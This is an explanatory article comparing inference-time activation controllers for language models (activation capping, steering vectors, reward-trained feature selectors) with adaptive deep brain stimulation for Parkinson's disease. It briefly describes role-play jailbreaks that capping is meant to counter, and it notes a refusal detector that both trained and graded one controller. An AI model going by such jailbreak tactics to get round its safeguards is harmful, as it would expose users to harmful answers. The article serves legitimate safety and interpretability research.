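# Safety Risks of Learned Controllers That Change a Model's Activations During Inference

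## What is an activation controller, and what does it share with a brain stimulator?

An activation controller is a small program that acts on a neural network while it runs. It reads some of the numbers the network has just computed, calculates what change to make, if any, and writes the result back before the network continues. The network's weights, which were set during training, stay the same. Researchers build these controllers mostly for large language models, because they can alter a model's behaviour with less computation than retraining. An adaptive brain stimulator has a similar design. It records electrical activity in a patient's brain and adjusts the current it delivers in response. For both devices, someone has to choose what to measure, how strongly to respond and where to stop. A poor choice can improve the measured value while harming the patient or making the model perform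 worse.

### One controller at one token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they write an answer one token at a time. For each token the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Activation capping, a method from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), intervenes between layers. It takes the activation vector h and computes how far h points along a fixed direction v. At one end of that direction lie activations typical of the model's default character, a helpful assistant; at the other lie those of characters it can slip into, such as a mystic or an invented human being. The result is a single number, the projection ⟨h, v⟩, and this is the controller's readout. The controller compares it with a threshold τ and applies

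h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Suppose the threshold is 5. If the readout is 7, the minimum is zero and the controller leaves the vector unchanged. If the readout is 3, the minimum is −2, so the controller adds 2v, which raises the readout to exactly 5 because v has length one. The model then runs its remaining layers on the altered vector and chooses its next token.

The researchers watched this direction because their three test models moved along it in simulated conversations. The models stayed near the assistant end while the user wanted help with code, and drifted away from it when the user described emotional troubles or questioned the model about its own awareness. The researchers then tried capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a harmful answer out of a model. These jailbreaks told the model to play a character who would comply. In the two models they tested, capping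 cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent with no loss on four tests of general ability. They picked the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on the same jailbreaks and ability tests, so the figure is for the best setting they found and may slightly overstate the effect.

The formula guarantees the readout, but experiments have to test whether behaviour follows. In one of the paper's tests, the projection during a first reply correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers in the next reply. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers when it played the demon.

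### Layers, steering vectors and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the way a transformer passes information along explains why adding a vector does anything at all. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write the work of layer k on one token's vector x(k) as two additions:

x′ = x(k) + Attention(Norm(x(k)))
x(k+1) = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

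Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) processes each token's vector separately. Norm rescales the numbers before each of these steps. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector, and the running sum is the residual stream. Anything a controller adds at layer 20 therefore carries over to layer 21 and beyond unless a later layer cancels it. It also affects later tokens, through attention and because the model may write a different word and continue from it.

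Changing behaviour in this way is called steering, and its simplest form is

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and the coefficient α sets the strength. The usual recipe for v is a subtraction. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property they care about, average the activations over each set, and take the difference between the averages. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) showed that two prompts can suffice, for instance "Love" and "Hate". With a vector for weddings, added at a well-chosen layer of GPT-2-XL, an old and small model, the completions turned to weddings more than 90 percent of the time, against about 2 percent without it.

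Vectors made by subtraction tend to carry along whatever else differed between the two sets of prompts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to obtain cleaner directions. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and then to rebuild x from that list. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form:

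z = Act(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Act is a simple function applied to each entry. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises rebuilding x badly and the second penalises using many or large entries in z. Each entry of z is a feature, and people can often say what it responds to, such as a topic, a tone or a kind of error. The decoder matrix W_dec gives each feature a direction in the residual stream, which can serve as a steering vector.

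### Fixed vectors, hand-designed rules and learned controllers

Papers on steering use the vocabulary of control engineering rather freely, and three different things are easy to confuse.

A fixed steering vector works in open loop. Its designer chooses the vector v and the coefficient α in advance, and the program adds αv at every token, whatever the model is doing. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, describes constant interventions as open-loop and reports that they often spoil the robot's task because the coefficient doesn't respond to changes in the situation. Its method measures an error at each step, the target value of some quantity minus its present value, and uses that error to adjust the coefficients. For example, when steering height, the target is twice the initial height.

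Nguyen and colleagues instead classify the usual fixed-vector steering methods as proportional controllers, the simplest kind of feedback, in which the correction is proportional to the error. They add two terms that respond to the accumulated error and its rate of change. The mathematics is sound, but the error is an average over training prompts, tracked from layer to layer, and the vectors are fixed before a user types anything. Such steering is still open loop in the sense that matters for safety, because the intervention does not depend on what the model is doing now.

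Closed-loop steering needs a readout from the present run. Some rules merely switch the intervention on or off: *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) uses one vector to recognise a kind of request and adds a second vector, which produces refusal, only when the first one matches. Activation capping goes further and fits the size of the push to the shortfall. Neither keeps a record of earlier tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, give their controller such a record. It converts the projection at each token into a standardised score ŝ, takes the error e = s* − ŝ from a desired level s*, and updates a fading average of past errors,

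ē ← (1 − β)ē + βe,

which covers roughly the last 1/β tokens. The probability of steering the present token is then p₀ + κₚe + κᵢē, cut off at 0 and 1, and a weighted coin toss decides whether αv goes in. The two numbers κₚ and κᵢ are gains: they set how strongly the controller responds to a given error. A single stray token barely moves the average, while a long drift builds it up and draws more steering. On two base models and three target behaviours, this rule and a memoryless one from the same paper shifted behaviour more than rival rules that could steer the same fraction of tokens, and the version with memory did best when that fraction was small.

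Every rule in the last paragraph is hand-designed, so a reader can use its formula and the readout to work out what the controller will do, or at least how likely it is to act. A controller trained by reward has no formula that a reader can use this way. The one that Cho and colleagues built for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, is a two-layer neural network. It takes in the whole residual-stream vector at one layer of the model, computes a score for each of about 16,000 SAE features, and adds the direction of the highest-scoring feature, multiplied by a coefficient c. It learned which features to choose by trial and error. On most tasks the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and on a test with harmful requests the reward came from a program that detects refusals. Accuracy on ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, rose from about 60 to 66 percent.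 The controller logs the feature it chose at each token, which is more than most learned programs offer, but the log doesn't show why it chose that feature.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) is an intermediate case. It learns a matrix that turns each activation into its own steering vector, which is close to zero for harmless prompts and points towards refusal for malicious ones. Training sets this rule, but the designers specify the intended output for each type of prompt, so the method leaves much less to be discovered in training than a reward does.

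### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

In Parkinson's disease, groups of nerve cells in the brain's movement circuits fall into abnormal rhythms, and patients become slow, stiff and shaky. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) treats this with electrical pulses. A surgeon places electrodes in one of two small structures deep in the brain, the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus internus, and runs wires to a battery-powered device on the chest. Conventional devices are open-loop, meaning that they deliver pulses day and night at settings a clinician has programmed, whether the patient is awake or asleep and whether medication is taking hold or wearing off. In *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's* (Hannon, 2026), Helen Bronte-Stewart, the Stanford neurologist who led the development of an adaptive system, compares this to taking two blood pressure drugs without ever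 measuring one's blood pressure.

In adaptive DBS, the implanted electrodes also measure local field potentials, the small voltages that many nearby nerve cells produce together. From these the device picks out the beta rhythm, between 13 and 30 cycles per second, whose strength rises and falls with the patient's difficulty in moving (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026, *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*). Beta is the biomarker, and it serves the same purpose as the projection in activation capping. In the simplest design, the device raises the current when beta is above a threshold and lowers it when beta falls below. Stimulation in turn changes the beta signal, which closes the loop. Monje, Karl and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson’s Disease*, report that activity in the lower part of the band, from 13 to 20 cycles per second, tends to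 decrease as stimulation increases, and that this decrease is associated with less slowness of movement.

Responsive stimulation for epilepsy works on the same principle. The implant monitors the cortex or the hippocampus for the abnormal activity that begins a seizure, then delivers a burst of stimulation to stop it. It stimulates only when it detects this activity, much as conditional steering acts only on matching requests, whereas adaptive DBS turns the current up and down. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* (Kachhadia, Sibhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the device reduced seizures by more than half in many patients in clinical trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2013.

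The first test of beta-controlled stimulation in people with Parkinson's disease was published the same year. It involved eight patients whose electrode wires still came out through the skin. According to a review by Kachhadia and colleagues, patients scored about 50 percent better on a standard rating of movement than in their off-medication state and about 27 percent better than under continuous stimulation, while stimulation time fell by 56 percent. The assessors did not know which treatment was running. A trial this small can show that the principle works, but not much more. Kachhadia and colleagues also warn that most of the evidence for closed-loop DBS comes from small, short trials, many of them unblinded, whereas open-loop DBS is supported by decades of large randomised trials.

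Conventional DBS has been approved for much longer than adaptive DBS. According to Monje and colleagues, the FDA approved DBS of the thalamus for Parkinson's disease in 1997 and DBS of the two targets described above in 2002. Approvals for adaptive DBS came in 2025. Medtronic (2025), the manufacturer, announced a CE mark for the European Union and the United Kingdom on 13 January, and FDA approval followed on 24 February. The adaptive mode is software, and Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson’s aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals* reports that more than 40,000 people already had the device and could have the mode switched on wirelessly. The results of the pivotal trial, ADAPT-PD, appeared in *JAMA Neurology* that September. A second manufacturer, Newronika (2026) of Milan, received a CE mark for its adaptive system in July 2026.

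### The two loops side by side

The table sets adaptive DBS beside a hand-designed activation controller and one trained by reward.

| Part of the loop | Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease | Activation capping | The controller of Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Electrode in the subthalamic nucleus or globus pallidus internus | Access to the residual stream at several layers | Access to the residual stream at one layer |
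| Readout | Strength of the beta rhythm (the biomarker) | Projection ⟨h, v⟩ on the assistant direction | A score for each of about 16,000 SAE features |
| Decision rule | More current above a threshold, less below it | Act only if the projection is under τ | Take the feature with the highest score |
| Actuator | Pulses through the implanted electrodes | Addition of a multiple of v | Addition of the chosen feature's direction |
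| Dose | Strength of the current | The shortfall, τ − ⟨h, v⟩ | Coefficient c, an average from training examples |
| Limit | A range of current that the clinician sets | The correction stops at τ | One feature per token, at a fixed c |
| Fallback | Continuous stimulation at a fixed setting | The unmodified model | The unmodified model |
| Intended outcome | Easier movement with fewer side effects | Fewer harmful answers, abilities intact | More reward on the task, such as correct answers |

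The fallback looks simpler for a model than for a patient, since the weights never changed and an operator can remove the controller. But if that happens halfway through an answer, the text written under steering remains, and the model continues from it. The decision rules also differ in whether they can reduce or skip an intervention. Capping leaves an activation unchanged whenever the projection is high enough, and adaptive DBS turns the current down. The rule of Cho and colleagues selects exactly one feature at every step, so it intervenes at each token whether or not intervention is needed.

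The comparison rests on the fact that both devices sense, decide and intervene, not on any similarity between neurons and activations. Mavrych and colleagues argue in a similar way within medicine. They divide stimulators, brain–computer interfaces and speech prostheses into the same stages and find the same bottlenecks recurring. But all of their cases are human implants, and applying the method to language models is a larger step. The comparison can suggest questions about a controller, such as how its readout behaves under untested conditions, but it cannot establish that a setting that is safe in a brain has a safe counterpart in a network. This is one of several limits that matter for designing safeguards.

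Few works directly compare activation controllers with brain stimulators. A talk entitled *Neurostimulation‑Style Steering of LLMs* uses the comparison for teaching, with the example of a Llama model steered to talk obsessively about the Eiffel Tower. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment closer to clinical treatment. Researchers damaged language models, built steering vectors from the transcripts of people with aphasia (a loss of language after brain injury), and tested whether removing the aphasia direction from a damaged model's residual stream would undo the lesion. This uses steering as a treatment, but the comparison is with a language disorder and doesn't involve a stimulator. Control theory provides a firmer connection. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1948, when the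 mathematician Norbert Wiener made feedback the central mechanism of self-regulating systems, and includes activation-level interventions among the ways of applying control ideas to language models today.

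## How does a controller learn from reward which activations to change?

A controller trained by reinforcement learning (RL) learns which activations to change from a score that its designers supply for the model's finished answer. A training algorithm adjusts the controller so that activation changes that preceded a high score become more likely. The controller starts without the explicit rule that hand-designed controllers have, including those built with PID and optimal-control methods. Control Reinforcement Learning, the method Cho and colleagues used to build their controller for Gemma 2 2B, is a useful example to follow through a whole training run because they also published the tests that count against it.

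### One training run

Reinforcement learning (RL) treats a task as a sequence of states and actions that ends in a reward. Here the state x is the current token's residual-stream vector at one chosen layer. The action a is a list of about 16,000 numbers, all zero except for a single one that marks the SAE feature to strengthen. The transition is the language model's computation from the altered vector to the next token's vector. The reward r comes when the answer is complete. The controller receives only part of the true state, because one layer's vector does not contain everything the model is computing. Cho and colleagues treat that vector as the full state to simplify the mathematics, and they justify this simplification by its results.

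The policy is the network that chooses. It turns x into one score μⱼ for each feature, and the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(μⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(μᵢ)

During training the controller draws a feature at random according to these probabilities, so now and then it tries an unlikely one. During evaluation it always takes the feature with the highest score. A mask narrows the choice. At the start of each answer only a small set of features is available, for instance those that are often active, and any feature that becomes active by itself joins the set. The change to the model is then

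x′ = x + c · aW,

where W is the SAE's decoder matrix and aW the chosen feature's direction.

Accuracy depends a good deal on the coefficient c, which is an average over training questions that the model answered correctly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the model answered 55.4 percent of questions correctly with a coefficient of 50 and 52.3 percent with 100, which is barely more than it gets unaided. Three attempts to vary c from token to token during inference all did worse than keeping it constant. One proposed explanation is that the policy learns features that suit one strength and work less well at another.

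A second network, the critic, looks at the same vector x and predicts the reward, V(x). The difference between the actual and the predicted reward is called the advantage:

A = r − V(x)

Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 and the answer turns out to be right, which earns a reward of 1. The advantage is 0.4, and training makes the chosen feature more likely in that state. Had the answer been wrong, the advantage would have been −0.6 and the feature would have become less likely. The algorithm that makes these adjustments, proximal policy optimization (PPO), maximises the average of

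min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

Here ρ is the probability that the updated policy gives to the chosen feature, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. With ε at 0.2, making a successful choice more than 1.2 times as likely as before does not increase the objective any further. This keeps a few lucky answers from changing the policy too much. The critic learns to reduce its squared error, (V(x) − r)².

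Every token of an answer shares the same reward. This hardly matters on MMLU, because the answer is one token long and the controller acts once. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the controller may choose a feature up to 1,024 times before it receives a reward based on whether the final number is right. A feature that did nothing then gets the same reward as the one that made the answer correct, and training needs many repetitions to distinguish them.

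Training takes little compute by the standards of the field. One run takes between about 37 minutes and 5.5 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The policy and critic together add 84 million parameters, 3.3 percent of the size of Gemma 2 2B, and steering makes answers 8 to 9 percent slower. But each task and each layer requires its own run, so the method produces a collection of specialised controllers.

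### What the controller achieved on Gemma 2 2B

With the controller, MMLU accuracy rose from 52.06 to 55.37 percent, a gain of 3.31 points. Most of that gain came from answering in the right format. The unsteered model often replied with an asterisk or a blank instead of A, B, C or D, and the test counts such replies as wrong. When Cho and colleagues restricted the unsteered model to the four letters, it scored 55.19 percent. The controller reached 55.55 percent in the same comparison, so better answers account for about 0.36 points. Better knowledge and better formatting raised the reward in the same way, and training mostly improved the formatting.

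The results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, call for even more caution. Refusals rose from 41.46 to 49.12 percent, but the program that detected refusals during training also graded the final test. If it mistakes a response for a refusal, the controller is rewarded for that response in training and credited for it in the test. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a separate evaluator. They point out that strengthening random features, which involves no training on the reward, raised refusals less. It still reached 45.35 percent, about half of the gain, and always strengthening the most active feature reached 48.03 percent. The learned controller therefore beat a rule that needs no learning by about one point, which is less than the standard deviation of its own score across three runs (1.59 points). The unsteered score had a standard deviation of 9.05 points, more than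 the whole improvement. A version that steers at several layers refused 87.14 percent of the requests, which shows that the method can have a much larger effect, but the same program graded that test too.

The best evidence that the policy learned something comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. On its ambiguous questions, choosing features at random lowered accuracy from 60.17 to 58.36 percent, and choosing the most active feature barely changed it, but the trained policy raised it to 65.86 percent. The size of the gain is uncertain because the spread across runs was 3.03 points. BBQ answers are also only one token long. On GSM8K, where the controller acts repeatedly and responds to the consequences of its earlier choices, accuracy rose by 1.03 points.

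The researchers also tested policies on tasks outside their training. The MMLU policy lowered GSM8K accuracy to 31.01 percent, 10.31 points below the unsteered baseline in that comparison, while the GSM8K policy left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. The size of the GSM8K drop is uncertain because the main results put the unsteered model at 54.62 percent, whereas the transfer test implies 41.32. Cho and colleagues attribute the second baseline to the choice of layer, but that choice doesn't affect a model without steering, so some other setting must have differed. There is a similar doubt about the small benefit they report on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. The HarmBench policy scored 86.35 percent there, exactly what the main results give for the unsteered model. This suggests that the policy did not make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

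On Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, refusals on HarmBench rose from 0.71 to 6.07 percent, and a policy trained to reduce needless refusals on XSTest slightly increased them.

The controller's log shows that on GSM8K, steering with a feature that responds to the word "vice" and related terms corrected eleven wrong answers and made four right ones wrong. A feature for mathematical expressions or equations corrected one answer and made ten wrong. With thousands of features to choose from, some of these ratios will be due to chance. Still, anyone who read only the labels would have approved the wrong feature, and Cho and colleagues conclude that labels are of little use for predicting what steering will do. They also concede that other methods, including Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning, can match or beat their accuracy with less computation, and they present the controller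 mainly as a tool for studying models.

### How much a fixed vector can carry

A controller that picks a new feature at every token had modest results, but experiments with a much simpler intervention show that changing activations can have substantial effects. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) adds one trainable vector at the end of each layer and freezes everything else. The model attempts each mathematics problem several times and receives a reward of 1 for each attempt with the correct answer in a marked box. RL uses these rewards to adjust the vectors, which start at zero. The vectors stay fixed after training, so the steering is open-loop even though reward shaped it.

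The vectors were compared with full RL training, which can change every weight. Across sixteen combinations of model, training set and test set, the vectors scored higher than full training in five, the same in one and lower in ten, by at most seven points. Both methods raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on GSM8K from 66.03 to 87.22 percent. Where the vectors scored lower, LoRA usually closed most of the gap. LoRA trains small matrices alongside the frozen weights, so its effect can differ from token to token.

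Sinii and colleagues infer that RL mostly brings out skills the model already has, but the result supports this only if, as they assume, a vector can only amplify what is present. Some of the gains are also suspiciously large. Qwen2.5 1.5B went from 0.63 to 73.84 percent on GSM8K, and a model with almost no grasp of arithmetic would be unlikely to acquire it from a few vectors. It could probably already solve many of the problems but failed to put the answer in the box, much as Gemma failed to write a letter.

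The follow-up paper *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which closed more than half of the gap to full training. The vector's main effect was to make the model begin its answer with the word "To". Appending "To" to each prompt without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Vectors at earlier layers worked differently and were harder to explain. The one at the second-to-last layer acted mostly through the MLP and also made words such as "calculations" and the symbols that open a code comment more likely.

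Trained vectors may not keep working after the model is updated, either. In the same study, vectors trained for one model often kept part of their benefit in another model from the same family, but those trained for Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did without vectors.

If one word can produce most of a trained vector's effect, a plain instruction in the prompt is a serious alternative to steering in general. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, note that prompting often outperforms steering on AxBench, a large test of both. They attribute this to the common practice of applying the same one-step change at every position. Their method learns to change the activations in several steps, and differently for each token. They report that it is the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench.

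A diffusion transformer makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a text prompt. Companies and researchers improve such models with RL, for example by rewarding legible lettering or a high score from PickScore, a program that predicts which picture people will prefer. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, took six image models that others had already improved by RL and fitted fixed vectors to imitate each one. When added to the model as it was before RL, the vectors recovered between 90.0 and 96.3 percent of the gain in reward. This is surprising because the words to be drawn differ each time, so one would expect the necessary changes to depend on the prompt.

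They then stopped using imitation and trained vectors directly by RL on a frozen Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The vectors achieved 104.6 percent of the gain from weight training on the lettering task and 103.6 percent on PickScore, and both differences exceed the statistical error. The vectors have 0.29 million parameters, compared with 18.8 million for weight training. People preferred the steered images to the original model's in 62 to 65 percent of comparisons and were evenly divided between the steered images and those from the weight-trained model.

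How can one constant vector help to write a different word in each picture? The vector itself carries no information about the prompt, but the layers it passes through do. Take one attention head, in which a part of the image with query q gives a share m of its attention to the text. Shifting every text key by the same vector δ changes that share to m′, where

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(qᵀδ/√d)

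and d is the size of the head. The factor on the right depends on q, so the same shift redirects attention strongly in one place and weakly in another. An experiment on the real model agrees with this picture. Meral and colleagues let the image read the text as the unsteered model would have encoded it, and left all else as it was. Only 20.5 percent of the gain in lettering and 10.5 percent of the gain in PickScore survived.

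Such vectors worked less well for teaching the model to draw a person it had never seen. For six invented people, fitted vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of what fine-tuning achieved. Steering seems better at directing abilities than at adding them. The more important finding for safety may be that the vectors fitted to the PickScore model reproduced its faults as well as its gains, though neither fault was a goal of the training. RL had cut the variance of colour to 0.550 of its original value and the variety among pictures for one prompt to 0.517, and the vectors cut them to 0.542 and 0.522. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a mild intervention, and the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much behaviour can change.

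### What other designs add

Fixed vectors set a high bar for controllers that adapt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-CAS*, built one with two levels of decision to reduce hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. The upper policy picks a functional group of neurons, such as those associated with language. The lower policy picks what to do to them, for instance scaling them, silencing them or adding noise, and how strongly. A learned mask then narrows the intervention to the neurons that matter for the present input. PPO trains both policies on the reward

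R = w_h ΔH + w_r ΔR + w_f ΔF + bonus,

where the first three terms are weighted changes in hallucination, relevance and fluency compared with the unsteered answer, and the bonus encourages the policies to try new actions. A second language model assigns the scores for open-ended answers, while multiple-choice questions use correctness.

The learned policies raised the average accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat across four multiple-choice tests from 68.78 to 73.68 percent. A fixed steering vector raised it to 73.36. Choosing actions at random lowered it to 65.70, so the policies did learn to avoid harmful changes, but they beat the fixed vector by only 0.32 points. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of true answers rose from 66.83 to 75.12 percent, but the share of informative answers fell from 99.51 to 94.22, so some of the gain in truthfulness may come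 from answers that commit to less.

Hsu and Yao (2026), in *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, let a controller work on the model's last hidden state before the answer begins. One policy decides how many refinement steps to take, from none to three. Another chooses a direction v and a signed step size α for each, and the state changes by

h ← h + αv.

The controller receives a reward at each step, equal to the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer minus a small penalty for computation. It therefore doesn't have to learn from a single reward for a thousand choices, but training requires the correct answer for every example. The total reward also includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

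Gemma 2B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, was 58.10 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 77.67 percent with the learned controllers. Refinement with a fixed number of steps and no learned direction reached 73.01 percent, about three quarters of the improvement. The rest can't be credited to the controllers alone, because the language model's weights were trained along with them. Hsu and Yao warn that the refinement is not interpretable and may be unsuitable where people need to follow the reasoning, as in clinical decisions.

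The KL penalty is one way to build a limit into the training objective. That limit is central to *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026). It searches for new vectors for each prompt instead of training a policy. The search looks for a separate vector at every position of the answer, applied just before the model computes its word probabilities, that raises a reward while keeping the output distribution close to the original.

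Reward is not the only way to train a controller. Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, who mention non-invasive brain stimulation as an inspiration, used labelled examples. Their network reads activations at the last token of the prompt and outputs a strength s and a weight w for each layer l. The change is

Δh = s · w_l · α · d,

with d a fixed direction from answering towards refusing and α an overall scale. Training pushes s towards 1 on harmful prompts and towards 0 on harmless ones. As with *AlphaSteer*, training on specified outputs leaves the controller much less to discover than a reward would.

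On Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised refusals of toxic prompts from 32 to 93 percent. A judge comparing answers to ordinary requests found the steered model as good as the original, though MMLU accuracy fell from 63.0 to 60.8 percent. Doubling α from 2 to 4 raised refusals by two percentage points, but the steered model lost more often on ordinary requests, and its win rate fell to 42.1 percent. Supervision did not remove the measurement problem, because Hegazy and colleagues computed the direction d from phrases such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", and their refusal detector checks first for the same phrases. Steering that only made those words more likely would be counted as an improvement in safety. Learned layer weights did outperform uniform ones, 93.0 percent against 71.8, but the claim that the controller learned which layers matter is weakly supported, because the training loss contains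 s and not the layer weights.

| Controller | What it reads | What it decides | How often it decides | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Residual stream at one layer | Which SAE feature to add | At every token | Correct answer, or a refusal detector |
| Sinii and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing after training | Never; the vectors stay the same | Correct answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | The input and scores of earlier answers | Group of neurons, type and size of change | Once per attempt at an answer | Correct answer, or a judging model |
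| Hsu and Yao | A summary of the last hidden state | Number, direction and size of steps | Up to three times before the answer | Probability of the correct answer |
| Hegazy and colleagues | The later layers at the end of the prompt | Strength, and a weight for each layer | Once per prompt | Labels: harmful or harmless |

### A stimulation controller trained on patients

Researchers can let a language-model controller try thousands of bad interventions, since a spoiled answer to a test question harms nobody. They can't experiment as freely with a patient's brain stimulator, so Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) designed their training around this limit in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*. Their four patients had a research version of an implanted stimulator. A tablet computer received the brain signals wirelessly, ran the controller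 and sent back a new setting every two seconds.

The state was a list of the last ten readings of the beta rhythm, covering twenty seconds. The action a was a fraction between 0 and 1 of the current that a clinician had already chosen for continuous stimulation. The controller could therefore reduce the treatment but never exceed the clinician's setting. The reward at each step was

R = −0.3a if beta was below a threshold,
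R = −1 − 0.3a if beta was at or above it.

Choosing these numbers is a medical judgement. Full current subtracts 0.3 from the reward, and a high beta reading subtracts 1. Ignoring later steps, switching the current off therefore gives more reward than full current whenever it raises the chance of a high reading by less than 30 percentage points. A patient might not agree with that trade-off, as the training reward didn't include tremor, slowness or the patient's opinion. Gao and colleagues left these out because they could measure them only once, at the end of a session.

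"Offline" means that the algorithm learned from recordings. The first recordings came from a controller that set the current at random within a range whose minimum protected the patient. Between monthly visits, the researchers trained new policies on all of that patient's recordings so far. They also trained a second network to simulate the patient and predict how each candidate policy would perform, and this prediction did include tremor, hand movement and the patient's rating. They tried only the most promising candidates at the next visit, under clinical experts' supervision. The researchers then condensed the successful policies from a network with layers of 400 and 300 units to one with layers of 20 and 10, so they could run on devices with little computing power.

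The learned controllers used 20 to 55 percent less stimulation energy than continuous DBS, and the reduction was significant in all four patients. Beta strength, speed of hand movement, tremor and patient ratings did not differ significantly from continuous treatment in the great majority of comparisons. With four patients and sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, these comparisons could easily miss a moderate loss of benefit, so they cannot establish the equal efficacy that Gao and colleagues infer. Each patient spent between three and four and a half hours in total under the learned controllers. This shows that a policy trained by reward can run safely under supervision for short periods, but it is little evidence of how the policy would perform during a night's sleep or after a change of medication at home.

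### Use outside experiments

None of the studies of learned activation controllers described here reports a deployment. Researchers tested the controllers on benchmarks, mostly using open models with one to eight billion parameters. Hegazy and colleagues recommend their controller as a practical safety layer for deployed models, but give no example of anyone using it that way. As of late 2026, this literature therefore has no public record of how such a controller behaves over months of ordinary use. A company could still be running one in its own product without having announced it.

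A controller like that of Cho and colleagues also needs a good SAE for the layer it acts on, and they note that none of matching quality is publicly available for the leading closed models. It needs a new training run for every task, too. A general assistant receives requests of every kind in a single conversation, so someone would have to decide which controllers should be active at any moment.

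## What signal should the controller read?

Gao and colleagues gave their stimulation controller a reward that penalized high beta readings. The controller would have received no penalty if a patient's hand shook while beta stayed low. Every controller that acts on a readout risks missing problems the readout doesn't capture, so designers have to decide what to measure before they decide how the controller should respond.

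A good biomarker has to meet four requirements. It has to rise and fall with the symptom in the individual patient, over the hours and days in which the symptom changes. It has to respond to stimulation, so that the device can detect when it has given enough. It has to stay readable despite noise, such as the heartbeats and movements that electrodes pick up along with brain activity. And it has to keep tracking the symptom once the loop is closed, when the device's own pulses also affect the signal. This last requirement conflicts to some extent with the second, because a signal that stimulation changes very easily may end up reflecting the stimulation instead of the patient's condition.

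### Beta power

Beta power, the usual signal in adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease, meets these demands only in part. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, report that it explains about 17 to 20 percent of the variance in motor severity across patients, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 to 0.45. That sounds poor, but it describes a comparison between patients, and a stimulator only ever deals with one. Suppose that patient i's beta power at time t is

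βᵢₜ = aᵢ + b · sᵢₜ,

where s is the severity of the symptoms, b is the same for everyone, and aᵢ is a personal offset that depends on such things as where the electrode sits. If researchers measure each patient once, and offset and severity are unrelated, the share of variance that beta and severity have in common is

R² = b²σₛ² / (b²σₛ² + σₐ²).

If the variance in beta due to patients' offsets is four times the variance due to severity, R² across patients is 0.2. But each patient's offset is constant, so beta follows severity perfectly within any one patient.

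The algebra shows only that good tracking is possible. *Subthalamic beta bursts correlate with dopamine-dependent motor symptoms in 106 Parkinson’s patients* provides some evidence that it happens. Larger drops in beta power after medication went with greater relief of symptoms. These were changes within patients, though each patient was measured in only two states. Earlier studies had also left a doubt because they recorded patients just after surgery, when the operation itself temporarily relieves symptoms. In *Subthalamic beta dynamics mirror Parkinsonian bradykinesia months after neurostimulator implantation*, Steiner, Neumann and colleagues (2017) recorded patients several months after surgery and found that beta still mirrored slowness of movement.

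*Suppression and Rebound of Pallidal Beta Power* reports on a single patient stimulated at a range of currents. Beta power and the patient's slowness correlated at 0.84 with stimulation at one electrode contact, but not significantly with stimulation at another. Above 4 milliamps, the patient became slower again and beta power also rose. This supports beta as a measure of slowness, but a controller that responds to high beta by increasing the current would make the patient slower in that range. Because the current changed both quantities, the correlation doesn't show that beta would track slowness when the current stays the same.

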